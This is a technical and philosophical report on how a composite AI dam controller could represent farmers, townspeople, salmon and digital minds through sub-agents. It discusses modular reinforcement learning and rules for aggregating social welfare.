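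The obvious way to choose the number of sub-agents is to count individuals. If salmon are sentient, each fish has a life that can go well or badly. Suppose there is still one farmer, but the town has 2,000 people and the river has 10,000 salmon, each with a sub-agent. The Even option now wins easily, with 72,006 points to 64,008 for Share and 30,010 for Irrigate. But the river also contains far more insects than fish, and if the insects had sub-agents, they could decide every outcome. Baum makes the same point about bacteria.

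Counting species would prevent this and give a rare fish as much weight as a common one. But a species has no experiences of its own, and its boundaries depend on how biologists classify animals. If they classified the spring and autumn runs of salmon as separate species, the original example would have two salmon sub-agents instead of one, and the controller would switch from Irrigate to Share.

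A designer could also count individuals but multiply their scores by the probability that they are sentient. Moret would give standing to any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, because a chance of harming someone is worse than no chance. The probability of sentience is disputed even for fish. Baum describes the research on fish as inconclusive, citing a 2014 review, while Moret sees strong evidence of sentience in vertebrates generally. In the town with 2,000 people and 10,000 salmon, a 10% probability that the salmon are sentient leads to Irrigate, 18% to Share and 25% to Even. It is hard to imagine evidence precise enough to distinguish 18% from 25% reliably. Weighting by probability also does little to limit the influence of very large populations, because a trillion insects, each with a one-in-a-million chance of sentience, would still get a million votes.

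Some people would give animals less weight because humans are more cognitively sophisticated. Baum observes that, by the same argument, humans should get less weight than any more sophisticated being, such as a superintelligent AI.

### Copies of digital minds

Digital minds make counting harder still, because someone can change their number at will. Suppose a data centre that uses the town's water runs one such mind, and Irrigate is worth 10 to it and the other plans are worth nothing. With four salmon sub-agents, the totals are 34 for Irrigate, 35 for Share and 36 for Even. If the owner copies the mind and both copies count, Irrigate wins with 44.

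Anyone with access could duplicate salmon sub-agents, but the arbiter can check their number against the number of fish. It has no such check on digital minds, since copying the software also copies the represented being. The designers could make identical copies share one vote, but if every copy has its own experiences, harming a thousand of them is worse than harming one. Denying standing to all digital minds would exclude beings that may deserve it just as much as humans. Baum compares this to apartheid, under which South Africa's white minority disenfranchised the black majority. Moret proposes letting the beings that already exist influence which minds are created next, which works only if nobody can create minds outside this process.

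Designers may also choose among defensible rules for bad reasons. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes how they could work out which acceptable option gives the result they want, then defend it on principle. An irrigation company could argue for one sub-agent per species and an angling club for one per fish. Both arguments are reasonable, but each group could have chosen its argument by calculating which rule favored it. Baum concludes that such systems need an ethical standard from outside the vote to separate good influence from bad, because the group's combined values depend on who has already influenced them.

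### Evidence about what is good for an animal

The builders of a sub-agent for salmon need evidence about what to put in it. Baum notes that researchers can observe animals' behaviour and scan their brains, but interpreting the results requires sweeping assumptions, since no designer knows what it is like to be a cow or a frog. Welfare scientists let an animal choose between two environments, or measure how hard it will work to reach one of them. They also measure injuries, disease and stress hormones such as cortisol.

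Each kind of evidence can mislead. An animal may choose food that makes it ill, and its cortisol can rise during mating or exercise as well as in distress. In Pacific salmon it rises during the spawning migration however a dam is run, so a sub-agent that treated every increase as harm would try to keep the fish from migrating. Combining several measures makes such mistakes less likely. If low flow warms the water, weakens the fish and reduces the number of young that survive, it is almost certainly bad for salmon.

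This evidence is enough to rank the three plans, but it doesn't show that Share is worth 5 points to the salmon and Even 6. Someone must convert temperatures, hormone levels and survival rates into points, then decide how a salmon's point compares with a farmer's.

### Legal guardians for rivers

Baum suggests measurement by proxy for beings that nobody can question or observe, including people who don't yet exist. In this method, someone else describes the views the being would have. Law already contains versions of this. Morris and Peng, in *Beyond Human Values*, compare several attempts to represent nature in government. In New Zealand, a 2017 act made the Whanganui River a legal person and gave two representatives, together called Te Pou Tupua, the authority to speak for it in court and in planning decisions. A port on the river obtained consent for dredging in 2025 and the work went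 ahead, but the approval process had to take account of the river's legal standing.

In India, by contrast, the Uttarakhand High Court declared the Ganga and Yamuna rivers legal persons in 2017 and appointed government officials as their guardians. According to Morris and Peng, these officials came from the same administration that had failed to control pollution for decades. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling four months later over concerns about liability, jurisdiction and practicality. Ecuador's constitution instead allows any person or community to bring a claim on nature's behalf. Courts there upheld nature's rights in nine of at least twelve cases between 2008 and 2016.

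Morris and Peng conclude that representation lasts when it rests on credible knowledge, independent guardians have a clear mandate, monitoring produces signals that powerful people can't ignore, and recognition can change a decision. These are sensible requirements for a river's sub-agent too, though we can't tell from a handful of cases which of these conditions made representation last, and winning in court doesn't prove that an ecosystem recovered. The Indian case suggests that the dam's operator should not build the salmon's sub-agent.

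Unlike salmon, a river has no experiences, so it is unclear what a guardian should protect on its behalf. One reader of the essay asked whether the earth wants to stay the same or to change, and in what way. A guardian can defend a particular flow or water quality, but somebody has to choose that target, either for its effects on fish and people or because they value a wild river for its own sake.

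### Proxies made from language models

In *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024) propose that generative AI should express the interests of nature and of future generations when people make collective decisions. They distinguish a right to voice, which lets an AI offer analysis and advice, from a right to decide, which could include a vote. A system that advises a conservation board has only a right to voice. A sub-agent whose scores are added into an arbiter's total has a share in the decision, so its errors can affect the outcome even if no human finds its advice persuasive.

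Researchers at United Nations University (UNU) in Macau have similarly suggested using AI proxies for future generations in climate decisions, and for other under-represented groups (quoted in Albrecht 2025, *AI Agents in Global Governance*). Albrecht, who works at UNU's Centre for Policy Research, is testing a system called Ask Amina/Ask Abdalla, in which 3D avatars represent the experiences of refugees and combatants on the border between Sudan and Chad. A language model produces the answers after retrieving relevant material from a knowledge base, which a separate "anthropologist agent" selects. Albrecht calls early experiments in the field promising but reports no comparison between the avatars' answers and those of real refugees.

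Researchers could make that comparison with refugees they can reach, but not with people who will live in 2100. As a partial substitute, they could train a model only on texts from before 1980, ask it what people in the 2020s would want from a reservoir, and compare its answers with what those people say they want. A good score would show only that the method worked for that period. Some interests are safer to assume than others. People in 2100 will almost certainly need clean water, and the sub-agent could represent that need without guessing at their politics.

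### A koala in a planning meeting

*Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning* (Tran, Tirado Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop at a 2025 conference that explored how people react when a machine speaks for an animal. The 15 participants were human–computer interaction researchers, from PhD students to senior academics, and worked in three groups on a bushfire scenario. Each group first chose a nonhuman to represent without special technology. Two groups chose a gum tree and represented it indirectly, for example through its role as fuel and simulations of how it burns. The third chose a platypus and told the story of one animal's life.

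The groups then talked to an AI koala. Its developers had interviewed specialists and written instructions for its identity, tone and the limits of its knowledge. Each group spent 10 to 15 minutes with a voice-only version, then saw the koala in a three-dimensional scene that a researcher viewed through a headset and projected on a screen.

Several participants found it hard to hear the voice as a koala's, partly because it sounded female and had an American accent. They also found its tone monotonous and hesitated to talk to one another while it spoke. They thought it was better suited to teaching than to advocacy, which would require it to challenge people's assumptions. Some doubted that one koala could speak for a population, let alone for several species. The visual scene made the koala's situation easier to understand, but one participant warned against turning animals into "Disney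 characters". Some suggested that a ranger might sometimes be a better spokesperson. Participants also asked how anyone could check what the koala said.

Tran and colleagues conclude that giving nonhumans a voice is not neutral translation. Their study is good evidence that presentation affects whether people accept a proxy. However, the participants were designers of such tools rather than emergency planners, and the workshop did not test whether what the koala proxy said about koalas was accurate. A sub-agent that only reports scores would have no accent to distract people, but scores can look more objective than they are.

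### Does the proxy only repeat its designer's views?

The most serious objection to all these proxies is that they may express their designers' opinions under another being's name. Even a small change to a score can change the winner. With two salmon sub-agents, the controller chooses Share, which scores 25 points to Even's 24 and Irrigate's 22. If a designer who favours the farmer scores Irrigate at 3 instead of 1 for the salmon, Irrigate wins with 26. An activist can also bias the result in the other direction. With one salmon sub-agent, raising the score for Even from 6 to 10 makes Even the winner.

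Unlike a farmer, the salmon can't look at its voter model and say that it is wrong. Language models may also be biased towards humans. Morris and Peng cite studies in which models trained on ordinary text tended to favour human interests over those of animals, as much human writing does.

The objection is less convincing when it implies that a proxy can contain only its designers' preferences. A salmon sub-agent that gave a dry riverbed 10 points would be mistaken on any reasonable view. Biologists can check its forecasts of water temperature and of how many young fish will survive the following year. If its designers publish these forecasts separately from the conversion into points, they have much less room to hide their own preferences in the facts. Their values still affect the conversion, and no count of fish can prove it correct.

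Several of the safeguards in this literature would help with salmon. Scheuermann and Aristidou recommend that experts examine a proxy's outputs and that its makers disclose where its training data came from. Independent guardians could control the sub-agent, with a budget that the dam's operator can't cut. But Albrecht also asks that people be able to opt out of their digital counterparts and adjust them, which would protect refugees but not salmon. The advice that proxies should add to direct participation rather than replace it doesn't help salmon either, since they have no other way to take part.

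Ecuador's rule suggests letting anyone challenge the proxy, since the client cannot. An angling club that thought the salmon's score for Irrigate was too high could demand the forecast and the conversion behind it, and the operator would have to answer before an outside panel. Two teams could also build salmon sub-agents independently and run the arbiter once with each. If both led to the same plan, any difference in their points would not matter for that decision. If one led to Share and the other to Irrigate, the guardians would know which scores to examine before anyone moved the gates.

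## How does the whole agent act when each sub-agent plans for its own being?

The value of an hour's water to the salmon depends on what the dam controller does for the rest of the summer. Each sub-agent therefore has to forecast later decisions that it will not make alone, and if the forecast is wrong, the whole agent can make serious mistakes.

### Why the values add up

The arbiter in Q-decomposition, the design by Russell and Zimdars, adds up the sub-agents' Q-values, and the addition has an exact justification. Suppose the designers want the controller to maximise a weighted sum of the beings' rewards:

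R(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(s, a)

Here Rᵢ is the reward of being i and wᵢ is its weight. Let π be the policy that the whole agent follows. Then the Q-value of an action for the total reward is

Q^π(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]

= E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)]

= Σᵢ wᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)]

= Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ^π(s, a)

The second line substitutes the weighted sum for R. The third uses the rule that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, which holds however closely the beings' fortunes are linked. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) use this result in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* and point out that each Rᵢ can be as complicated as the designers like, as long as the Rᵢ are combined in a weighted sum.

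The derivation assumes that every sub-agent evaluates the same policy π with the same discount factor γ. Suppose instead that the farmer's sub-agent discounts by 0.5 a month and the salmon's by 0.9, and that in month three the controller must choose between 10 points for the farmer and 8 for the salmon. At month zero, these are worth 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25 and 8 × 0.9³ = 5.8, so the controller plans to leave the water in the river. In month three, neither payoff is discounted, so it irrigates. The controller could keep to its plan by multiplying the farmer's weight by 0.5 and the salmon's by 0.9 every month, but after a year the salmon's weight relative to the farmer's would be more than 1,000 times what it was at the start.

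Keeping the values separate also helps designers see what each one does. MacGlashan and colleagues measure the influence of one part of the reward by how much the agent's chosen action would change if that part were removed. A part can have a large value and almost no influence, either because its value is about the same whatever the agent does or because another part outweighs it. In a dam controller, this measure would reveal a salmon sub-agent whose hourly reports never affect the gates. However, learning many values is harder than learning one. On eight simulated control tasks, a naive version of their algorithm did worse than the ordinary undivided one and needed two changes to its training to catch up.

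### The illusion of control

The obvious way for a sub-agent to learn is Q-learning, a standard algorithm that values the next situation by the best action available there. After each step it updates its estimate as follows:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α[rᵢ + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, rᵢ is the reward just received and α sets how fast the estimate changes. The maximum selects the action that is best for the sub-agent's own being. This would be correct if the sub-agent chose the next action, but the arbiter chooses it. Researchers call this mistake the illusion of control.

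Suppose the reservoir holds one last release of water, and only the farmer and the salmon have a claim on it. The controller can compromise now, which gives each of them 6 points, or wait a month. If it waits, it can then send the water either to the fields, which gives the farmer 10 points and the salmon none, or to the river, which gives the salmon 10 and the farmer none. For simplicity, neither discounts future points.

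| Action | Farmer | Salmon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise now | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Wait, as each sub-agent values it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Wait, then fields | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait, then river | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The arbiter compares 20 with 12 and waits, although waiting can only ever produce 10. Each sub-agent has valued a future in which its own being gets the water, and the arbiter has added up two futures that cannot both happen. In general,

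Σᵢ wᵢ maxₐ Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ maxₐ Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s, a)

The left side is the sum of the sub-agents' separate forecasts, and the right side is the highest total that any single action can achieve on the same values. The two are equal only if some action is best for every sub-agent. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that the agent therefore overestimates the value of states in which the sub-agents disagree. This bias is awkward for a composite agent because it favours keeping the most contested decisions open.

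If the agent can wait indefinitely, it may never act. Laroche and colleagues describe an agent that can stay put, reach one goal worth r₁, or reach another worth r₂, and whose run ends when it reaches either. Under Q-learning, staying put has a total value of γr₁ + γr₂. When the goals are equally valuable, this is more than the value of reaching one of them for any γ above one half, so the agent stays where it is forever. They call such a state an attractor. Breaking ties at random would not get the agent moving, because staying put is valued strictly higher than reaching either goal.

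Attractors cannot occur if no action is worse for any sub-agent than losing one turn. Some scheduling problems meet this condition, because working on one job only delays the others. The dam problem does not meet it, because water sent to the fields is no longer available to the fish.

Laroche and colleagues tested this in a small maze game, Pac-Boy, with 75 places where fruit might appear and two ghosts that moved at random. The agent gained 1 point for each fruit and lost 10 for touching a ghost, and each possible fruit had its own sub-agent. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, the Q-learning sub-agents drove Pac-Boy to the centre of the maze, where it stood still until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4, it played almost perfectly, because distant fruit hardly counted and it went to the nearest one. A low discount factor suits this game, but a dam controller that used one would give very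 little weight to next year's fish.

One reason to still use the flawed method is that its values are easy to learn. In another test, the team trained neural networks on 1,000 examples from a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits. The exact values would have produced better play in principle, but the networks learned the sub-agents' biased values more easily from so few examples. This advantage disappeared as γ approached 1 and the attractors dominated the agent's behavior.

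### Learning from what the arbiter does

The remedy is to replace the maximum with the value of the action a′ that the arbiter actually takes next:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α[rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

This algorithm is Sarsa, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. In the example, the arbiter finds after a month's wait that the fields and the river have equal totals. If it flips a coin, each being gets 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise, so each sub-agent's value for waiting settles at 5. If the arbiter always favours the fields, the values settle at 10 for the farmer and 0 for the salmon. The total value of waiting is 10 in both cases, and the arbiter now chooses the compromise. It must still try waiting occasionally during training so that the sub-agents can learn what follows.

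Russell and Zimdars report that sub-agents reach the globally optimal policy with Sarsa but not with Q-learning. "Optimal" here means only that the policy maximizes the weighted sum. In *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) later proved convergence for a wide class of algorithms that includes Q-decomposition. They also warn that when one part of the reward has a very large weight, a small error in estimating it can outweigh the other parts. A salmon sub-agent that counts for 10,000 fish would also have its forecasting errors multiplied by 10,000.

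Laroche and colleagues proved a similar result for sub-agents that evaluate the arbiter's policy, provided each one sees the full state of the world. A sub-agent that sees less can't always predict the arbiter. For example, a salmon sub-agent that ignores wheat prices may misjudge when the controller will irrigate. In Pac-Boy, the sub-agents saw only the player's position and their own fruit, and the method still played almost perfectly. It also outperformed the short-sighted Q-learners when the team added random noise to the rewards, even when its noise had 100 times the variance of theirs. One maze game is weak evidence for the general case, but it suggests that the full-state condition is stricter than practice requires.

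A sub-agent could also assume that all later actions will be random. This removes attractors but makes the agent overly cautious. It would refuse to cross a bridge, because random steps on a bridge are likely to lead to a fall. In Pac-Boy, an agent built this way rarely collected all the fruit.

Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, repair the total instead of the parts. Their self-driving car has one value function per pedestrian, computed as if that pedestrian were the only one on the road. A neural network then learns a correction:

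Q*(s, a) ≈ Q_combined(s, a) + δ(s, a)

In simulations of pedestrian avoidance and of a fishery with several boats, the corrected agent did better than both the uncorrected agent and an agent trained on the whole, undivided problem. The drawback for a composite agent is that the correction term δ doesn't represent any of the beings. When the correction reverses a decision, we can no longer tell from the sub-agents' values whose interests prevailed.

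With Sarsa, each sub-agent's values still belong to its own being, but they depend on the other sub-agents. If the designers add a sub-agent for the otters or raise the townsperson's weight, the arbiter will act differently, and every existing sub-agent has to relearn what its being can expect.

### Values, votes and commands

Sub-agents don't have to submit a value for every action. They can submit a ranking, or only the action they prefer. W-learning, a method from the 1990s, adds one number to that preferred action: how much the sub-agent expects its being to lose if the arbiter follows another sub-agent instead. The arbiter then takes the action of whoever has the most to lose. Applied to the three summer plans from the start of the report, the designs give different results:

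| Each sub-agent submits | The arbiter takes | Result | Sensitive to one sub-agent's scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value for every plan (Q-decomposition) | The highest total | Irrigate | Yes |
| A ranking (Borda count) | The most points | Irrigate | No |
| One plan and an expected loss (W-learning) | The plan of the sub-agent with the largest loss | Even | Yes |
| One plan (command arbitration) | The plan of a sub-agent it selects | Depends on the arbiter's own reward | No |

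Under W-learning, the salmon win because they would lose 5 points with Irrigate compared with their favourite plan, while the farmer and the townsperson would each lose only 4 with Even. Adding a thousand townspeople with the same scores would make no difference, since the outcome depends only on the largest single loss. Doubling the farmer's scores would change the outcome, because the farmer's loss would then be 8.

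*Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds two versions of an arbiter, one that selects a single module at each step and one that weights them all. The modules may contain rules and logic as well as learned skills. A dam controller like this could include the legal minimum flow as a separate module, without anyone training a sub-agent to discover it.

Simpkins and Isbell used command arbitration in their bunny simulation and gave the arbiter a reward of 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. The arbiter learned equally well whether the modules used Sarsa or Q-learning, because it didn't use their Q-values and so inflated values couldn't affect its choices. The illusion of control can still affect the actions that sub-agents choose. For example, a farmer's sub-agent that has control for an hour may save water for irrigation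 next week, when another sub-agent will be in control.

### The argument that no arbiter is ideal

Every row of that table has a weakness, and there is a general reason for this. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argue that many methods for combining modules treat them as parts of a single goal, so that their values are comparable from the start. Real modules often have conflicting goals, and then nothing guarantees a common scale. They treat the modules as a society and the choice of action as an election, which brings in Arrow's theorem, a famous proof that no voting rule can have every property one would want. Simpkins and Isbell list the properties an ideal arbiter would need:

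- It works for any possible set of modules (universality).
- If every module prefers the same action, it takes that action (unanimity).
- Its choice between two actions does not depend on whether a third is available (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- Rescaling one module's Q-values does not change its choice (scale invariance).
- No module always gets its way (non-dictatorship).

When there are three or more actions, no arbiter has all five properties. Without a common scale, an arbiter can use each sub-agent's ranking of the actions but can't compare how much is at stake for each sub-agent, and Arrow showed that rankings alone are not enough. Summing Q-values violates scale invariance. The Borda count violates independence. In the earlier example of 100 voters and ten options, it ranked Y ahead of X, but X would win by 55 to 45 if the other eight options were removed.

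The impossibility argument needs a stronger version of scale invariance than the list suggests. Suppose the arbiter multiplies the three scores for each plan instead of adding them, which gives Irrigate 100, Share 280 and Even 216. Multiplying all the salmon's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten, so Share still wins. This arbiter also meets the other conditions as long as all scores are positive. But adding ten to each of the salmon's scores makes Irrigate the winner, with 1,100 against 840 for Share and 576 for Even. The impossibility holds when the zero point of each scale is as arbitrary as its unit. If the designers can agree on what zero means for each being, they can avoid the impossibility by multiplying the scores.

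Bhat and colleagues gave up non-dictatorship. They proposed a "benevolent dictator", a module that makes the final choice, but did not specify how it should decide. Simpkins and Isbell's arbiter learns how to decide. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Gupta, Anand and colleagues, addresses the same problem of mismatched scales for modules built from deep neural networks. This is a good solution for software, since programmers can reuse each other's modules without adjusting the rewards. But when the modules stand for beings, whoever writes the dictator's reward still has to make the interpersonal comparison.

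### Putting one being first

Designers who want to protect one being absolutely can rank the sub-agents in a strict (lexicographic) order, so that the second sub-agent chooses only among the actions that the first rates equally best. Exact ties are rare, so designers allow a small tolerance ε, and the second sub-agent chooses among all actions whose value to the first is within ε of the best.

A plain sum can't guarantee such an order, so the algorithm in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* transforms the values before adding them. For two sub-agents, with the first having priority, the total is

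Q(s, a) = ln c(s, a) + Q₂(s, a)

where c(s, a) is 1 if maxₐ′ Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a permitted action keeps the second sub-agent's value. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so no value of Q₂, however large, can rescue a forbidden one. The word "soft" refers to a style of learning that keeps many nearly optimal actions in play instead of settling on one, which leaves the lower-ranked sub-agents more to choose from.

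Suppose the salmon come first in the dam example. With ε = 0, only Even is permitted. With ε = 1, Share is permitted too, and the farmer's sub-agent chooses it. With ε = 5, all three plans are permitted, and the farmer's sub-agent chooses Irrigate. The tolerance ε is measured on the salmon's own scale, so nobody has to compare the salmon's points with the farmer's, but the choice of ε largely determines which plan the whole agent follows.

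The algorithm's inventors tested it on simulated robots whose first priority was to avoid an obstacle and whose second was to reach a goal. In a flat arena with an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U, they first trained the two sub-agents separately and combined them without further learning. The agent never hit the obstacle but sometimes got stuck inside the U, because the goal-seeking sub-agent had learned its values as if it could drive straight through. This was another case of the illusion of control, and the same remedy worked. The sub-agent relearned its values under the combined policy, using only stored data, and the agent then drove out of the U and around it. None of the five methods they compared it with kept collisions at zero while learning to reach the goal, though some reached it faster by going through the obstacle. The priorities also held for a simulated robot arm with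 nine dimensions of movement, while an arm that added the two sets of values together moved through the forbidden space.

These were two tasks of one machine, and the obstacle didn't move. A river is less predictable, and if a learned Q-value underestimates the danger of low flow, the rule would permit actions that harm the fish, however high their priority. The designers also have to set the tolerance, ε, by hand, which the inventors acknowledge can be difficult when a neural network estimates the values. The tolerance applies to each decision separately, so small losses can add up. If the salmon can lose up to 1 point every time the gates move, and γ is 0.99 per move, their total discounted loss can reach 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points without any single decision breaking the rule.

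## Which rule should combine the sub-agents' interests?

With a strict order of priority, the designers don't have to compare the salmon's points with the farmer's, but a being near the bottom gets only what the others leave. If every being's interests should count in every decision, the arbiter needs another kind of aggregation rule. The best-known candidates are the weighted sum, the Nash product, maximin and majority voting, and they don't all lead to the same decision about the dam.

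### Four rules, three plans

Write uᵢ(x) for the score that plan x has in being i's column. The weighted sum multiplies each score by the being's weight, wᵢ, and adds up the results:

Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ(x)

The Nash product comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. It starts from a disagreement point, which gives the score dᵢ that each being would have if the parties reached no agreement, and multiplies the gains over that point:

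Πᵢ (uᵢ(x) − dᵢ)

A plan that leaves anyone below the disagreement point is not eligible. Maximin selects the plan whose lowest score, minᵢ uᵢ(x), is highest. Majority voting compares the plans in pairs, and a plan wins if it beats each of the others. The table uses equal weights and a disagreement point of zero for everyone. Its last two columns show what the arbiter would choose if the designers doubled all the salmon's scores or added 10 to each.

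| Rule | Irrigate | Share | Even | Choice | Salmon doubled | Salmon plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 21 | 20 | 18 | Irrigate | Share | Irrigate |
| Nash product | 100 | 280 | 216 | Share | Share | Irrigate |
| Maximin | 1 | 5 | 6 | Even | Share | Irrigate |
| Majority | 2 wins | 1 win | 0 wins | Irrigate | Irrigate | Irrigate |

Neither change to the scores affects the river itself. Doubling makes the salmon's loss under Irrigate look twice as large, so the sum switches to Share. Maximin also switches to Share, because the salmon no longer look badly off there on the doubled scale and the rule now protects the townsperson instead. Measured on the original scale, doubling raises the salmon's score from 1 to 5 under the sum but lowers it from 6 to 5 under maximin.

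Designers who use the sum therefore need to know how a one-point gain for the salmon compares with a one-point gain for the farmer. Those who use maximin need to know whether a salmon at 6 is as well off as a farmer at 6. The Nash product needs neither comparison, because rescaling anyone's scores doesn't change how the products rank. But it still involves a view about whose gains matter, because it treats a given percentage change as equally important for everyone. Moving from Share to Irrigate raises the farmer's score by 25% and the townsperson's by 43%, and lowers the salmon's by 80%. These percentages are meaningful only if zero is a meaningful point on each scale. Majority voting passes both tests because it uses only the order in which each sub-agent ranks the options.

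Many economists have thought it meaningless to compare happiness between individuals. Ng defends such comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, partly with the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea that the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive could help put different people on one scale. A farmer might be able to report such increases, but a salmon can't. Even if biologists could find the salmon's threshold, treating one perceptible increase as equally important in a fish and a person would still be a moral assumption.

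### The case for adding up

The most famous argument for the weighted sum is John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. When Harsanyi (1955) published *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist Abram Bergson had already recommended that people choose the formula for social welfare freely, according to their own ethical judgments. The theorem narrows that choice to a sum. It concerns lotteries, which are gambles over outcomes with given probabilities, and a fixed population. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its assumptions as follows:

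- The ranking of lotteries as better or worse overall obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- For each individual, the ranking of lotteries as better or worse for that individual obeys them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that there are utilities uᵢ and positive weights wᵢ such that one lottery is better overall than another exactly when it has a higher expected value of Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ.

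A coin toss shows why maximin fails these assumptions. Suppose the controller can either give the farmer and the salmon 5 points each or toss a coin between two plans. One plan gives the farmer 10 points and the salmon 1, and the other does the reverse. The toss gives each of them 5.5 points on average, so the third assumption makes it better overall. An arbiter that applies maximin to each possible result values the toss at 1 and refuses it. If the arbiter applies maximin to the averages instead, it accepts the toss, but it then values the toss at 5.5 and each possible result at only 1. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this, because a gamble between two equally good results can't be better than either of them. The Nash product fails in the same two ways.

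One can also take the example as evidence against the assumptions. Someone who thinks a coin toss is fairer than simply giving the farmer the water has a reason to reject the first assumption. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality in itself has a principled reason to reject the third. Such a person might well prefer giving each party 5 points to a toss that always leaves one of them with 1.

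Amartya Sen and John Weymark object instead to what Harsanyi concluded from the theorem. Its utilities come from rankings of gambles. The farmer's scores of 10, 8 and 6 put Share halfway between Irrigate and Even, but this means only that Share is as good for the farmer as a coin toss between the other two. Sen and Weymark see no reason to think that Share is also halfway in well-being. Greaves replies that before decision theory the word "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity, so Harsanyi had no independent measure to get wrong. Either way, a salmon score that biologists have calculated from water temperatures and survival rates isn't automatically the kind of utility that Harsanyi's theorem adds up.

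Greaves accepts another criticism, that the theorem doesn't fix the weights. An arbiter that gave the salmon's interests a thousandth of the weight of the farmer's would satisfy all three assumptions. The argument also requires everyone to use the same probabilities, so it fails when the beings hold different beliefs about the world.

The usual complaint about adding up scores is that it sacrifices minorities. With ten townspeople instead of one, Irrigate gets 111 points, Share 83 and Even 72, and Irrigate would still get 110 if it killed every fish. But the problem may be the scoring scale, not the addition. If extinction is far worse for the salmon than a good harvest is good for the farmer, the salmon's honest score for extinction might be −50, and Share would then have the highest total.

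Prioritarians think that a gain matters more when it goes to someone badly off, so they add up a function of well-being that flattens as well-being rises. With square roots and the original three parties, Share gets 7.71, Even 7.35 and Irrigate 7.32. Logarithms give the same ranking as the Nash product with a disagreement point of zero, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If the scores are utilities in Harsanyi's sense, both formulas conflict with his assumptions, as the coin toss showed for the product.

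### What happens if nobody agrees?

Zero was a convenient disagreement point for the dam, but other choices are just as easy to defend, and each of the three plans can win:

| Without an agreement | Disagreement point | Irrigate | Share | Even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets anything | (0, 0, 0) | 100 | 280 | 216 |
| The farmer and the town use their wells | (6, 6, 0) | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| The law guarantees a minimum flow | (0, 0, 4) | Not eligible | 56 | 72 |

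A party with a good fallback does better under this rule. That makes sense in a negotiation where people can walk away, but salmon can't, and their fallback is poor partly because of the dam. The designers could instead use the undammed river as the disagreement point. But if the salmon would score 8 there, none of the three plans gives them a gain, so the arbiter has no plan it can choose.

A defender of the Nash product can reply that a fallback (the disagreement point) is at least easier to establish than an exchange rate between the interests of fish and farmers. A court can determine the legal minimum flow, or how people operated the gates before they had the controller. This is a good answer if such a fallback exists and the parties accept it as fair. Otherwise, whoever sets the fallback can effectively choose the plan.

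### How much should the worst-off count?

Maximin gives the salmon their favourite plan, but it would do so almost regardless of how much the others lost. Suppose a fourth plan gave the farmer and the townsperson 10 points each and the salmon 5.9. The controller would still choose Even, so the farmer and the townsperson would lose 8 points between them for the salmon to gain a tenth of a point. A being that is very hard to satisfy can determine the choice by itself. If disease keeps the river's otters at 1 point under both Irrigate and Share and at 1.1 under Even, an otter sub-agent is enough to settle the choice on Even, however much the others stand to lose.

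The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin by asking what people would choose if they didn't know which member of society they were going to be. Harsanyi had asked a similar question and reached the opposite answer. Unlike Rawls, he assumed that the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and follows ordinary decision theory. For the dam, such a chooser would expect 7 points from Irrigate, 6.7 from Share and 6 from Even, so they would take Irrigate despite a one-in-three chance of being the salmon. Rawls's chooser would take Even, in case they turned out to be the salmon.

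Designers who find both attitudes extreme could set a floor. The arbiter would first discard any plan that leaves someone below 5 points, then choose the plan with the highest sum among the rest, which is Share. A floor of 5 would also fail with the sick otters, because no plan could raise them to it. The designers could instead set each being's floor relative to the best the dam can do for it, but they would then need to justify treating the otters' 1.1 as good enough.

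### Majority voting and Arrow's theorem

Majority voting ignores how much each being stands to gain or lose. Irrigating wins by two to one whether the salmon would lose a single point or die. Its defenders can reply that voting avoids doubtful comparisons between beings, and that a proportional rule can spread wins across many decisions, but neither reply protects a being that wouldn't survive losing the first vote.

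Voting in pairs may also produce no winner. Suppose the three parties had these rankings:

- Farmer: Irrigate, Share, Even
- Townsperson: Share, Even, Irrigate
- Salmon: Even, Irrigate, Share

Irrigate then beats Share, Share beats Even, and Even beats Irrigate, each by two to one. A controller that always switched to the plan a majority preferred to the current one would never stop switching.

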